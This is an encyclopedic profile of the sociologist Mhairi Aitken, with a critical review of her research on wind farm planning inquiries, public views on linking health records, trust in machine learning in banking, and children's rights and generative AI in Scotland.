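# Mhairi Aitken: Career, Research and Public Views on AI

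## Career outline and doctoral research on a Scottish wind farm

Mhairi Aitken is a sociologist who studies the social and ethical side of data and artificial intelligence, particularly the public's role in decisions about them. She previously studied wind farm planning, research using health records, and machine learning in banking. The University of Glasgow's *Mhairi Aitken* (2025), a short profile from July of that year, lists her as Senior Ethics Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre in London that specialises in AI and data science. She often comments on AI in the media, where she has argued that talk of superintelligent machines distracts from the harm AI already does.

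The outline of her career comes mainly from two undated biographies, one from the Alan Turing Institute and one from The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers.

| Period | Institution | Post and subject |
|---|---|---|
| To December 2008 (date of thesis) | Robert Gordon University, Aberdeen | Doctoral research on wind farm planning |
| 2009 to 2018 | University of Edinburgh | Research Fellow; public engagement with health data research |
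| After Edinburgh; exact dates not stated | Newcastle University Business School | Senior Research Associate; machine learning in banking |
| After Newcastle; year of joining not stated | Alan Turing Institute | Ethics Fellow, later Senior Ethics Fellow |

Neither biography mentions a first degree or the year she joined the Turing. Her promotion appears to have come between November 2023, when Research Live (2023) still called her an ethics fellow, and September 2024, when the University of Glasgow's *Mhairi Aitken* (2024) used the senior title.

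She was on the 2023 international list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics. Neither the University of Glasgow nor Advertising Week, an organiser of marketing events, explains in its biography of her who compiles the list or how, so it is hard to judge how much the listing means. By 2023 she was also an Honorary Senior Fellow at the University of Wollongong in Australia, in a centre that studies public engagement and values in health. By September 2024 she had become a Visiting Senior Lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, and she still held both honorary posts in July 2025. Earlier, in 2016, she was one of four winners of the Edinburgh heat of FameLab, a contest in which researchers explain their work in three minutes. Her subject, according to the Usher Institute's *Usher researcher wins FameLab competition heat*, was data linkage for health research, which means joining records about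 the same people from different sources.

### Public engagement as a subject of study

Public engagement means involving people outside a profession in discussing or shaping decisions about research, technology or policy. It ranges from inviting comments on a finished plan to giving people a share in deciding whether the plan goes ahead. Sociologists are interested in it because someone has to choose whom to invite, which matters are open for discussion and what counts as a good argument, and those choices can determine much of the outcome before the discussion begins.

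Aitken's doctoral thesis, *Power and Wind Power* (2008), approached the subject through science and technology studies, a field that examines how social influences enter scientific work and how experts and the public deal with one another. The field was divided at the time over the public's role in technical decisions. In 2002 Harry Collins and Robert Evans had proposed separating the rights people have because of their expertise from the rights they have because a decision affects them. They thought the public could have too much say in technical decisions as well as too little. Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne objected that experts answer questions somebody else has framed, and that the public needs a chance to contest the framing. Aitken largely agreed with Jasanoff and Wynne, and the wind farm let her study what happens when people try to contest it.

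### The wind farm and the inquiry

In the mid-2000s the UK expected to miss its renewable energy targets, and many academics blamed local opposition to particular wind farms. Aitken asked whether objectors had that much power. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of social science, jointly funded the work with Scottish and Southern Energy (SSE), a large energy company with its own wind farms. Seonaidh McDonald was the principal supervisor, and Peter Strachan and, in the final year, the sociologist of science Steven Yearley also supervised.

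Aitken explains in the preface that she first meant to find out why opposition arose, so that developers and policymakers could respond to it. She then found that most existing studies treated opposition as a problem to manage, and recognised the same assumption in her own design. She decided to study objectors, supporters and developers on equal terms.

Company funding made that harder. Many local objectors suspected her of working for the developers, and she sometimes felt guilty that SSE might not be getting what it expected. Her link with the company also gave her access that few researchers have had. During the public inquiry she stayed in the same hotel as the developers' team and talked with them over breakfast and dinner. She kept her distance from the opposition group at that stage and interviewed its members later. She answered truthfully when people asked about her funding but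 did not raise it herself, and she believed that at least one objector gave an interview without knowing about it. Aitken treats this as a problem of informed consent, and it is a real one, since that person might have refused or spoken more guardedly on learning who was paying.

The developers planned 16 turbines, each 107 metres high to the blade tip, on a hillside in rural central Scotland. Aitken withheld the name of the site to protect the people involved. The developers applied for permission in 2003. At a crowded meeting in August 2004, the councillors said they were "minded to approve", against the advice of their planning officers. In January 2005 the officers now advised approval, but the councillors refused permission, citing mainly a risk to the local water supply. Newspapers called it a victory for people power. The developers appealed, and a reporter, an official appointed by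 the Scottish Executive to decide such appeals, held a public inquiry between March and July 2006. That September the reporter granted permission and ordered the council to pay the developers' costs.

Aitken had chosen the case before the inquiry began, because it looked like a success for objectors. None of the official bodies that the council had to consult had substantially opposed the plan, so the refusal seemed to result from the local campaign. The campaigners were also unusually well connected, which made them good candidates to sway a decision about a wind farm. A prominent law lord gave evidence for them, and a Member of the Scottish Parliament and a retired MP independently spoke against the plan.

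She began with 700 letters of objection in the council's files and sorted their contents into 132 themes. She counted 536 tick-box cards that the campaign group had printed, 51 copies of a standard letter and 125 letters that people had composed themselves. (These add up to 712, but the difference is too small to alter the pattern.) Birds were the most frequent subject overall, with 18 per cent of all mentions, and 96 per cent of those mentions came from the cards. In the letters that people wrote themselves, birds accounted for only 9 per cent of mentions, and the most frequent subject was the turbines, mostly their appearance and size.

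Aitken then observed the whole inquiry, keeping a diary on days that could last 17 hours. She measured how much space the reporter's decision gave to each subject, and interviewed ten people, five in favour of the wind farm and five against. She could trace what happened to an objection as it went through the system by comparing the letters with the decision.

Objectors tended to feel that even one osprey death would be too many, whereas the reporter dealt mostly with whether the ospreys crossing the site came from a nearby Special Protection Area, since those birds had stronger legal protection. People also wrote that old bridges and narrow lanes would lose their character if the developers widened them. The reporter's conclusions included one paragraph on roads, which considered whether the lorries could get through safely. Residents contested the technical evidence too, arguing that the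 developers had surveyed the water supply after heavy rain and recalling shortages in other years. One rider, whom Aitken does not identify, worried about meeting a turbine lorry on a frightened young horse and was advised to contact the developers before going out.

Aitken also noticed that a local witness and the experts were addressing different kinds of question. The witness submitted fourteen "what if" questions, such as what if the work affects the water, or what if it disturbs the black grouse. The experts had already testified on how likely such things were. The witness wanted to know what would follow if they happened anyway and, as Aitken understood it, who would be held responsible, but the inquiry never addressed this.

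She concluded that the objectors had been able to delay the outcome but not determine it. Aitken, McDonald and Strachan (2008) published the comparison of the letters with the reporter's decision in *Locating 'power' in wind power planning processes* and reached the same conclusion.

Aitken deliberately avoided judging whether the arguments against the wind farm were right. Her evidence shows convincingly that the reporter translated people's concerns into the terms of planning policy, and that much of what they cared about was left out. It is less useful for distinguishing objectors who lost because nobody listened from those who lost because their case was poor. One objector with professional experience in the field conceded that the water supply was a weak ground for refusal. The objectors also had some influence through delay, which used up the developers' and the council's time and money,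 and which Aitken allows might make other companies more cautious.

### Lukes's three dimensions of power

Aitken described what had happened in terms of the three-dimensional view of power that the political theorist Steven Lukes set out in 1974. Lukes held that power lies in winning decisions, controlling what is up for decision, and shaping what people want.

Winning decisions is the most visible kind of power. Robert Dahl, whose work Lukes was criticising, studied power in the American city of New Haven by counting whose proposals succeeded and whose failed. By that measure, the Scottish objectors won in January 2005 and lost in September 2006.

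Control of the agenda is harder to see, because it keeps a matter from reaching a decision. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had drawn attention to it before Lukes. At the inquiry it was explicit, as the reporter told the parties in advance that they could not challenge the merits of government energy policy. Yet the letters contained 716 comments on wind power as a technology, including claims that it was inefficient, unnecessary or too heavily subsidised. Nobody could argue those points at the hearing, although the reporter later relied on national policy in subject after subject.

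Lukes himself added the power to shape people's beliefs and wishes so that they never object. Aitken saw this in how the campaigners behaved. Their card emphasised birds, which sounded objective, over the look of the turbines, which might sound like a matter of taste. At the inquiry they hired a lawyer and found expert witnesses, and their side also argued about credentials, even though this favoured the richer party and put residents' own knowledge of the place at a disadvantage. In her reading, they had come to accept that expert knowledge belonged at the centre of such decisions.

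This last part of the analysis is the least secure. Critics of Lukes, including Ian Shapiro, have complained that his third dimension depends on "real interests" that no researcher can observe. Aitken replies that her case demonstrates its practical value, but the same facts allow a simpler explanation, which is that the campaigners knew how planning worked and chose the arguments most likely to count. Several objectors openly criticised experts in their interviews but accepted that they had to present their own case in the experts' language, which looks more like tactics than belief. If so, the cards and the hired witnesses are further evidence of who controlled the agenda. Both explanations are consistent with the finding that the objectors had limited influence.

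### What a single case can show

Aitken claimed that the mechanisms she had observed would turn up in other inquiries, but not that they showed how often objectors fail, which one wind farm cannot establish. She tested her claim in a chapter comparing her material with Wynne's study of the 1977 inquiry into a nuclear reprocessing plant at Windscale and Yearley's study of a dispute over a peat bog in Northern Ireland in the 1980s. Wynne had described an inquiry that admitted "hard facts" and shut out questions of trust. Yearley had watched a lawyer attack witnesses' credentials and methods rather than their conclusions. These findings closely resemble those from the Scottish case, but they are less independent than they look, because Aitken selected the two studies partly for sharing her theoretical outlook, and Yearley was one of her supervisors.

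Her other test used five more Scottish wind farm appeals, the only ones whose reports she could download in October 2007.

| Council area | Turbines | Letters of objection | Developer's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perth and Kinross | 12 | 1,077 | Allowed |
| Perth and Kinross | 10 | 192 | Dismissed |
| Perth and Kinross | 18 | 86 | Allowed |
| Aberdeenshire | 6 | 442 (and 402 in support) | Dismissed |
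| Highland | 10 | Not stated | Dismissed |
| Aitken's case | 16 | About 700 | Allowed |

Aitken found no connection between the number of objections and the result. Six decisions are too few to rule one out, but they do show that many objections did not guarantee refusal. Size seems to have mattered more. Every scheme with over ten turbines was approved and every smaller one was refused, possibly because reporters were weighing local damage against the contribution to national targets. Half of the developers failed, however, and Aitken acknowledges that approval was not automatic. Visual impact was among the subjects that reporters discussed most in the five other decisions, and residents' letters in her case discussed it more than anything else. Reporters could evidently take up a concern that residents shared, but Aitken's evidence suggests that they did so on policy grounds and that the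 strength of local feeling carried little weight by itself.

### From wind power to later work

Aitken also used the thesis to criticise other academics for citing opinion polls in favour of wind power without examining them, treating opponents as mistaken, and recommending participation as a way of getting projects approved. She thought participation meant little unless the developer was prepared to abandon the project. Her case study also cast doubt on the usual advice that developers should be more open. Opposition had formed while residents still thought quite well of the developers, and residents were angry first at the council. Their relations with the developers worsened later, partly because the developers refused to supply an electronic copy of an environmental statement that cost £100 on paper.

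She returned to this criticism in a 2010 article in *Energy Policy*. In 2014 she, Claire Haggett and David Rudolph reviewed good practice in community engagement over wind farms. The review came closer to the practical advice she had declined to give in her thesis.

From 2009 onwards, Aitken often helped organise public engagement, which she had previously watched others do. Her wind farm research suggests asking who set the question in those projects, who took part, and what their answers could change.

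## Public attitudes to health data and to AI in banking

### Linking patient records in Scotland

At the University of Edinburgh, Aitken worked on public engagement with research that uses patient records. Much of this work was for the Scottish Health Informatics Programme (SHIP), which joined four Scottish universities with the data division of Scotland's National Health Service (NHS). The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, and two public research councils funded SHIP. The UK-wide Farr Institute of Health Informatics Research, which ran from 2013 to 2018 according to the Usher Institute's *Why the public should be data research partners*, later took up similar work.

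Scotland suited this research because everyone registered with a general practitioner (GP) has had a single identifying number since the 1970s. A computer can join GP and hospital records that carry the same number. Where older records lack the number, specialists estimate how likely two records are to belong to the same person. SHIP planned, for example, to study diabetes by linking a new national register of patients with other routine data. Researchers had previously arranged such links one study at a time. SHIP (2012) proposed a National Safe Haven, a secure setting inside the NHS for linked data. The Scottish Government's *A Health and Biomedical Informatics Research Strategy for Scotland* (2015) described work on one national and four regional safe havens, all following SHIP's principles.

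Research of this kind often goes ahead without the explicit consent of the people whose records are used, so SHIP wanted to know what the public would accept. In *Core Programme 4*, its plan for public engagement, SHIP promised that the answers would inform the rules for using data. It also called engagement essential for "maximising research participation" and sought support for its own aims. This second motive resembles one that Aitken had criticised in her wind farm thesis.

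Aitken told Understanding Patient Data, a body that explains how the health service uses records, that her daily work included running discussion workshops, public panels and surveys, and publishing summaries in plain English. She also performed comic shows about health data at the Edinburgh Fringe, including one called *Hands off my club card*.

### From trust to trustworthiness

Aitken worked closely with Sarah Cunningham-Burley and Claudia Pagliari, who helped lead SHIP's public engagement. When the team interviewed the programme's scientific managers, it found that many wanted to use engagement to secure public trust. Some thought informing the public would be enough, while others were willing to change SHIP in response to what people told them.

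In *Moving from trust to trustworthiness*, Aitken, Cunningham-Burley and Pagliari (2016) argued that raising public trust is the wrong aim. An organisation is trustworthy if it deserves trust because of how it acts, but it can be trusted without deserving it. People who campaign to raise trust assume that the public's doubts are mistaken, but some are reasonable. The three thought researchers should instead find out what people doubt and change their own practices where the doubts are sound.

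The team held eight focus groups, with 50 people in all, between October 2010 and February 2011. The groups included patients with diabetes, users of mental health support, teenagers, nursing researchers and members of an organisation for people from black and ethnic minority backgrounds. In September 2011 the team put similar questions to 28 delegates at a SHIP conference, most of whom worked with data.

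The delegates and the focus groups wanted different things from openness. Many delegates thought researchers should publicise the benefits of their work, which one called "promoting the success stories". The focus groups asked who would decide on access, who would answer for mistakes and what the penalties would be. One nursing researcher asked, "I wonder who the captain of this ship is really then?" People generally trusted GPs and universities more than drug companies, though many would accept companies' involvement with proper safeguards. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that having an academic run the discussions may have made universities seem more trusted than they were.

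Because the fifty participants were recruited for variety, the study can show what sorts of concern exist and how people reason about them, but not how common each concern is in Scotland. The argument for trustworthiness does not depend on how common the concerns are, since a question about penalties deserves an answer even if few people ask it.

A harder problem is that people who distrust an organisation may also distrust its efforts at openness. Aitken and her co-authors took this point from the sociologists Nik Brown and Mike Michael, along with the proposed remedy that decision-makers show they have struggled sincerely with competing views. The remedy is the weakest part of the paper, because officials can fake anguish, and even real anguish gives an outsider little evidence about whether records are safe. Penalties and public seats on a committee are much easier to check.

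In March 2012, 41 people attended three further workshops in Dundee, Edinburgh and Glasgow, where participants asked for something like this. According to SHIP's *Your Data and Health Research*, they wanted wider membership of the committees that authorise access to records, and a public role in choosing research priorities. The report described these and other preferences as relevant for SHIP to address, but did not commit the programme to any particular change. About a quarter of those who filled in the evaluation form were researchers, so the audience was probably better informed than most.

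### The 2016 review

By this time many other researchers had asked the public about health data. *Public responses to the sharing and linkage of health data for research* (2016), by Aitken, de St. Jorre, Pagliari, Ruth Jepson and Cunningham-Burley, brought together the qualitative studies, which report what people said in interviews and discussions.

Aitken and her four co-authors searched five databases in April 2014 and found 1,502 papers, then added 19 from reference lists, experts and other searches. Aitken and Jenna de St. Jorre screened the papers separately and resolved their disagreements. Of the 25 studies selected, twelve were from the UK and ten from North America. The two then coded the studies line by line, without a preset list of labels, and grouped the labels into descriptive themes and then into seven broader ones. The other three authors checked a sample of nine studies.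 De St. Jorre and Jepson were new to the subject, which gave some protection against the others finding what they expected.

People in the studies widely supported research, but always with conditions. The most important were that the research should benefit the public and that they could trust whoever held the data. They also wanted confidentiality, security and someone to hold accountable for misuse. Many disliked companies profiting from patient records, but would accept it if the public benefit came first and some of the money returned to public services.

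Views on consent were less settled. People often wanted researchers to ask permission each time at first, then moved towards more flexible arrangements after discussing the practical difficulties. Some who did not object to the research still wanted to be asked, as a courtesy. Aitken and colleagues concluded that consent may matter less to public acceptance than trust in the institutions. That is plausible, but the participants had spent hours learning about safeguards, which most patients will never do.

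The studies had between 14 and 217 participants, with an average of about 55. People had to volunteer their time, and the reviewers suspected that sceptics were less likely to do so. Combining 25 such studies widens the range of views but does not make them representative. The studies are also not fully independent, since members of the review team wrote or co-wrote three of them, and two pairs of papers appear to draw on the same interviews or focus groups. These overlaps barely weaken the finding that support is conditional, because so many of the studies report it. The claim that support is "widespread" is less secure, because it depends on how many people hold that view.

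The review also left open what people meant by public benefit, although Scottish researchers had to demonstrate it to get access to records. Aitken, Porteous and colleagues (2018), in *Who benefits and how?*, put the question to 69 people at day-long workshops in Perth, Glasgow and Aberdeen. They recruited participants on the street, paid them £80 each and set quotas for trust in institutions, among other things, which should have brought in more sceptics. Participants wanted benefits to reach as many people as possible, but also saw value in research aimed mainly at vulnerable groups. They spent much of the discussion on whether the promised benefits would arrive at all.

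### Choosing between conditions

Someone who wants confidentiality, public benefit and no private profit may have to give up one to get another. A discrete choice experiment measures such preferences by asking people to choose between whole packages. Quiroz-Aitken, McAteer and colleagues (2018), in *Public Preferences regarding Data Linkage for Health Research*, ran one in Scotland with the polling company Ipsos MORI. (The university's catalogue lists Aitken as Quiroz-Aitken; the article itself uses Aitken.) This was one of the choices:

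| Feature | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Universities only | Universities, NHS or government |
| Records linked | GP and other NHS records | NHS records with social care, education, or employment and benefits records |
| Purpose | Any reason | Only to benefit directly the people in the records |
| Profits | Invested in public services | Shared with the public |
| Oversight | Scottish Government | The relevant public service |

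Respondents could pick either scenario or reject both. Anyone choosing the first accepted research for any purpose in exchange for narrower data, among other things. A single choice does not show which feature decided it, but in August 2016, 1,004 people each made six choices between scenarios that combined the features differently. A statistical model could then score each option by how much it raised the chance that people chose a scenario containing it.

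The importance of a feature is the gap between its best and worst options as a share of the total for all five features. The records linked had a gap of 0.92 out of 3.05, or 30 per cent. The use of profits accounted for 24 per cent, the purpose of the research for 18, the researchers for 16 and oversight for 12. The favourite arrangement was for university or NHS researchers to use only health records for general public benefit, with profits going to public services and an independent body in charge.

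This ranking depends on which options the researchers offered. The broadest linkage included data from private companies, such as online shopping accounts. If that option were removed and the other scores stayed the same, the gap for records would fall to 0.51, and both profits and purpose would matter more. The experiment therefore shows strong resistance to adding commercial data, but is weaker evidence that the type of record matters most in general.

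*Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* (Tully, Bernsten and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 974 people in Sweden, where researchers use national registers much more routinely. Mary Tully of the University of Manchester led the study, and Aitken was the third of four authors. The results were very similar, except that Swedes cared more about oversight, whose share by the same calculation was 19 per cent. The model predicted acceptance of 82 per cent in Scotland and 86 per cent in Sweden for a typical project, in which university or health service researchers used health records for public benefit under public oversight.

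These percentages exclude the firmest opponents. Opening questions let people answer that data linkage was unacceptable under any circumstances, and the survey ended for anyone who did. The Scottish article reports 461 such people in one place and 457 in another, and Sweden had 513. They made up about a third of those who either finished the survey or gave this answer. If all of them had refused the typical project, acceptance would have been about 56 per cent in both countries.

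Quiroz-Aitken and colleagues excluded people who rejected every scenario because their answers could not show how they weighed one feature against another. That makes sense for ranking conditions, but it makes the study a poor guide to overall support. Those excluded were not necessarily all absolute opponents, and some may have been rejecting the choices on offer. In Scotland, only 67 left at the first question, on the purpose of research, while 135 left at the question on types of data and 145 at the one on profits. Tully and colleagues later accepted that they might have been too cautious in removing these people.

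### The consensus statement and social licence

A practice can be legal and still lack public acceptance, which researchers call a social licence. Aitken and her colleagues often cited the English care.data scheme as a warning. The scheme was meant to link GP and hospital records, but it had to be put on hold after public opposition.

In April 2017 the Farr Institute's public engagement team held a workshop in Manchester to agree on good practice. The 31 participants came from six countries and included academics, practitioners, policy specialists and members of the institute's four public panels. Aitken turned the transcripts into a first report, then drafted a statement with Tully, Carol Porteous and Cunningham-Burley. The participants, the panels and some invitees who had missed the workshop commented on successive drafts until all the authors agreed. Aitken, Tully and colleagues published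 the result in 2019 as *Consensus Statement on Public Involvement and Engagement with Data Intensive Health Research*, with Aitken as lead author.

The statement's premise is that the public is not "a problem to be overcome". Aitken also criticised research on wind farms for treating the public this way. Under its eight principles, institutions should commit to public engagement and act on the findings, be clear about the purpose of engagement, and be open about both the research and the engagement. Communication should go both ways and include a broad range of people. Engagement should start early and continue, lead to identifiable change, and be evaluated.

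Acting on the findings is the most demanding of these, and the statement does not settle how much weight clear public opposition should carry. The agreement is unsurprising, since the organisers had invited people who already worked on public engagement or public attitudes. Whether engagement produces a social licence is a separate question, and *Public Involvement and Engagement in Big Data Research* (2024), a review of later work, found little literature on how engagement affects public trust. In *Defining Patient and Public Involvement and Engagement Tasks in Health Data Research* (2026), Evans, Robinson and colleagues set out to define specific tasks that would make token involvement less likely.

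### Machine learning in banking

At Newcastle University Business School, Aitken applied these ideas in FinTrust, a project on trust and machine learning in banking. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, another public funder, paid for it. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases, for instance to estimate whether someone will repay a loan.

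Aitken, Ehsan Toreini and colleagues (2020), in *Establishing a social licence for Financial Technology*, borrowed the idea of a social licence from mining, where a company can hold every permit and still face local opposition. They argued that financial companies should work with the public to align their use of data with public values, as a complement to regulation. The comparison is limited because bank customers would find it harder than a mine's neighbours to organise and withhold a social licence, since they are scattered and may not know that software helped to refuse them a loan. This makes regulation more important.

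In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2020), Toreini, Aitken, the computer scientist Aad van Moorsel and others began with four qualities that social scientists associate with trust: ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability. They then considered how technical methods for making AI fair, explainable, auditable and safe might support those qualities at each stage of a system's life. The paper was conceptual and did not test whether customers would trust a bank more for using such methods, or whether that trust would be justified.

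*Keeping It Human* (Aitken, Magdalene Ng and colleagues, 2020) reported on the project's focus groups about AI in banking, whose participants wanted people to remain involved in the service. Like the Scottish groups, these identified a concern but did not measure how many customers share it. They also took place before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, so attitudes may have changed. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72 per cent would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed its use.

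## Work at the Alan Turing Institute and research with children

By autumn 2021 Aitken had joined the Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme, which studies how public bodies use AI and advises them on it. According to the Institute, the programme's staff worked with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. They also surveyed the public about deepfakes and online misinformation, and estimated that AI could help automate about 84 per cent of repetitive service transactions across government.

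The programme's ethics fellows studied the harm such systems might do and who should have a say in them. Besides children, Aitken studied regulation, generative AI (which produces text, images or other content on request) and data justice, or fairness in how organisations use data about people. Her colleague Michael Katell also worked on data justice. According to EMWA's *Mike Katell*, he studied fairness in medical AI and the effects of generative AI on creative workers.

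Aitken did much of her policy work with colleagues. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems* (2022) had six authors: David Leslie, who led the programme's ethics research, Christopher Burr, Aitken, Katell, Morgan Briggs and Cami Rincon. They wrote it for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. Under their proposal, developers would analyse the risks of an AI system in its setting, consult the people it affects, assess its impact on their rights, and then assemble evidence that they had dealt with any problems. In late 2024 the Council adopted an impact assessment that grew out of this work. Aitken's share in the Council's version is hard to judge, because the author list doesn't show who wrote what and the Council adopted its version more than two years after the proposal. Aitken was also first author of *Common Regulatory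 Capacity for AI* (2022), with Leslie, Florian Ostmann, Jacob Pratt, Cosmina Dorobantu and Helen Margetts, the programme's director. It recommended that British regulators pool their expertise on AI in a shared hub.

### From UNICEF's guidance to four Scottish schools

Aitken's research with children began with UNICEF. In autumn 2021 she and Briggs were working on the second version of its policy guidance on AI. Under the guidance, governments and companies should protect children, provide fairly for their needs, and let them take part in developing and using AI. Scotland had adopted it in the national AI strategy that March. Steph Wright, then head of the Scottish AI Alliance, which helps carry out the strategy, recalls the first conversations with the two researchers in a foreword to *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I*, Children's Parliament's final report on the project that followed.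 Wright does not explain what either of them contributed to the guidance.

The project ran from 2022 to 2025 and involved 140 children. Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's rights organisation, led the work with the Alliance and the Turing. The partners followed a children's rights approach, treating children as holders of rights under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, including the right to be heard. The main investigation involved 116 children from one class each in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Stirling and Shetland. The others joined later, when two classes in Edinburgh and Dundee helped make educational films.

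The Turing paid for the first stage and supplied ten questions to guide it, ranging from what children already knew about AI to whether they felt they had any say in its use. *Exploring Children's Rights and AI*, Children's Parliament's report on that stage, describes work with 87 children aged 7 to 11. Of the 78 who answered an opening survey, only 11 were confident that they knew what AI was and what it did in their lives. One ten-year-old in Edinburgh said, "Is the school bell AI? I think it probably is!"

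The adults therefore had to teach the subject before asking for opinions about it. Turing staff invented a game in which children wrote rules for an AI cat flap that had to recognise cats. In another exercise, the children gathered data at their own schools and designed a system to predict what playground equipment was needed. Some in Edinburgh wanted it to allow for disabled children, who might need different equipment. When the adults described a system that predicted children's needs from data about their early years, the children objected that it would need newer information.

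Between workshops, 13 "Investigators" met online for six 90-minute sessions and reported what their classmates thought. In March 2023 they presented the results to more than 400 AI professionals at the Scottish AI Summit. The organisers had picked children who were keen on the subject or might benefit educationally or socially. That was reasonable for a project meant to build confidence, but these children had more influence on the final wording than their classmates, and the keen ones may have been more hopeful about AI than the other children.

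In the second stage, each class took one theme and spent a day with a local organisation working with AI and another day with an artist. The children near Stirling, for instance, met doctors and researchers developing diagnostic tools. The Investigators then turned the main points into twelve calls to action, three for each theme, and presented them to Scottish Government officials and others in June 2024.

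| Class | Theme | Artwork | One of the three calls on this theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirling | Fairness and bias | Soundscape with homemade instruments | Adults should ask for children's views when designing or using AI |
| Glasgow | Safety and security | Animation | Companies should not train AI on children's data without asking the children |
| Edinburgh | AI in education | Dance | AI should support teachers and not replace them |
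| Shetland | Learning about AI | Printed placards | Schools should include AI in the curriculum |

The children had some control over the agenda, which the objectors at Aitken's wind farm inquiry had lacked. Adults chose the opening questions, but the themes came from the children's answers, and the partners revised those themes after further discussion. Education produced so much material that it became two themes.

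Even so, the calls don't show what Scottish children would have said unprompted. The workshops began with lessons on children's rights, then covered bias and data collection, and the calls are largely about those subjects. Aitken's health data research had the same problem. A wider Children's Parliament survey of 1,269 children and 507 school staff across Scotland supports some of the calls. It found that children were not learning about AI at school and that teachers lacked the materials to teach it.

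### The effect on Scottish schools

Children's Parliament claims to have directly influenced Scottish education. From August 2024 its staff sat on a working group that drew up a curriculum framework for AI, and children's rights became one of the framework's founding principles. Judy Robertson, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, credits the organisation's project officer Sandra Rabbow with campaigning for this. The claim is convincing because Robertson helped write the framework and names the person responsible.

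The Scottish Government was also close to publishing guidance for teachers in early 2026. Children's Parliament says the children's views explicitly informed it and points to the line "A.I. should support not replace human-centred teaching", which closely follows one of the calls. The resemblance is good evidence that officials read the calls, but weaker evidence that the children changed the policy, since many adults already held that view. A government director said only that work was continuing on the call to put AI in the curriculum.

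Other effects are easier to trace to the children. The researchers who had met the class near Stirling planned more workshops with patients and families, and colleagues began setting up a group of children and parents to advise on research at Glasgow's children's hospital. In Australia, the Digital Child research centre set out to repeat the project in 2026. Teachers and others downloaded material from the project's teaching pack 4,722 times in six months, though downloads do not show how many used it in class.

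Nearly all the reported changes are in education and research. The children also wanted companies to collect less data about them, but Children's Parliament does not report that any company has changed its practice. Scottish officials and teachers were present and could make changes in schools, but the firms that collect most of the data are much harder to reach.

The project also failed to give children a lasting role in AI policy, one of its original aims. Its organisers devoted the final stage to teaching materials instead, and acknowledge that "sustained and embedded mechanisms eluded us". They blame adult-centred decision-making and a reluctance to commit to formal routes into policy. This is the most serious shortcoming, because without a lasting role, children are consulted only when adults choose to ask them. The workshops also took place only in mainstream schools, leaving out children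 in special schools and those taught at home.

### The 2025 study of generative AI

ChatGPT appeared a few months into the Scottish project, and the Turing's next large study with children, funded by the LEGO Group, was about generative AI. The institute's AI for Public Services team surveyed children, parents and teachers, and its Children and AI team ran workshops in Scottish schools with Children's Parliament. The survey report, *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2025), has seven authors. Aitken is not one of them, though she led the institute's research on children and often presented the study in public.

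The surveys covered 780 children aged 8 to 12, their parents or carers, and 1,001 teachers. Twenty-two per cent of the children said they used generative AI, including 52 per cent of those at private schools and 18 per cent of those at state schools. If the figures are unweighted, only about 90 of the children were at private schools, so the 52 per cent could easily be ten points too high or too low. The gap is still far too wide to be due to chance, but it does not show whether the schools caused it, because parents who pay fees can also afford more devices and may use AI at work.

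At an event covered by the education magazine Tes, Aitken also said that children with additional learning needs reported much higher use of generative AI for "communication and connection", and that this needed a lot more attention. The difference in use does not show whether these children were getting help with a real difficulty or turning to a chatbot because they lacked company.

The figure of 22 per cent may be inaccurate because it depends on children recognising generative AI when they use it. The first Scottish classes often could not tell which of their devices and apps used AI, and companies have since built it into search engines and messaging services. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had reported in November 2023 that 40 per cent of online children aged 7 to 12 used generative AI, nearly twice the Turing's later figure. Use is unlikely to have halved between the two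 surveys, which had different samples and questions, and the gap suggests that either figure could be far from accurate.

Use has almost certainly grown since. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) presents AI as one of the main trends in British children's online lives. The Independent's *Should parents worry about their children using AI?* (2026) cites a survey by the research network EU Kids Online, in which about seven in ten European children, including some from the UK, reported using generative AI. That survey included teenagers, who use it more, so comparing it with the Turing's 22 per cent overstates the growth. The Turing's figure is best read as the share of younger children who knowingly used generative AI at an early stage.

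### Workshops, energy and the funder

In the workshops, children aged 9 to 11 learned how generative AI works and tried it. When they could choose between it and ordinary art materials for creative tasks, many chose the art materials. Some decided against generative AI after learning how much energy and water it uses, according to TechFinitive's *Children are using AI*. The researchers named environmental impact as a major concern for children.

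The children made a considered choice, since they had something to give up, but it also depended on what the adults told them. A figure for a whole data centre sounds alarming, while the share for a single picture may sound trivial, and a ten-year-old cannot easily check either. The finding shows that children of this age will act on environmental information about AI, but not how many British children worry about the subject, because most have never had such a lesson.

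The LEGO Group sells toys, and increasingly digital play, to children of the same age. It might welcome the finding that children like working with their hands, as well as a recommendation that companies develop safe AI products for children. According to the Alan Turing Institute (2025), the LEGO Foundation, a charity connected with the company, also funded Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children, the UNICEF framework that the researchers used to judge children's wellbeing. Nothing suggests that the company altered any results. A funder is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask, and here the researchers gave play and creativity a good deal of attention. The gap between private and state schools has no obvious commercial use to a toy company, which is some reason to think the researchers reported what they found.

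### The Children's AI Summit

In February 2025 the Turing and Queen Mary University of London held a Children's AI Summit in London for about 150 children and young people aged 8 to 18. The LEGO Group was again among the sponsors. The children's messages went into a manifesto for the heads of government and company leaders who were due to discuss AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris days later. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the children wanted better education about AI, which the Scottish classes had also asked for.

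The manifesto and the twelve Scottish calls to action both went to Paris. The Beneficial AI for Children Coalition, an international group, highlighted the Scottish project there, but there is no record of any government changing its position because of either document. A one-day event gives children less time to learn and change their minds than two years of workshops. A manifesto of short messages also lets adults pick the ones they like.

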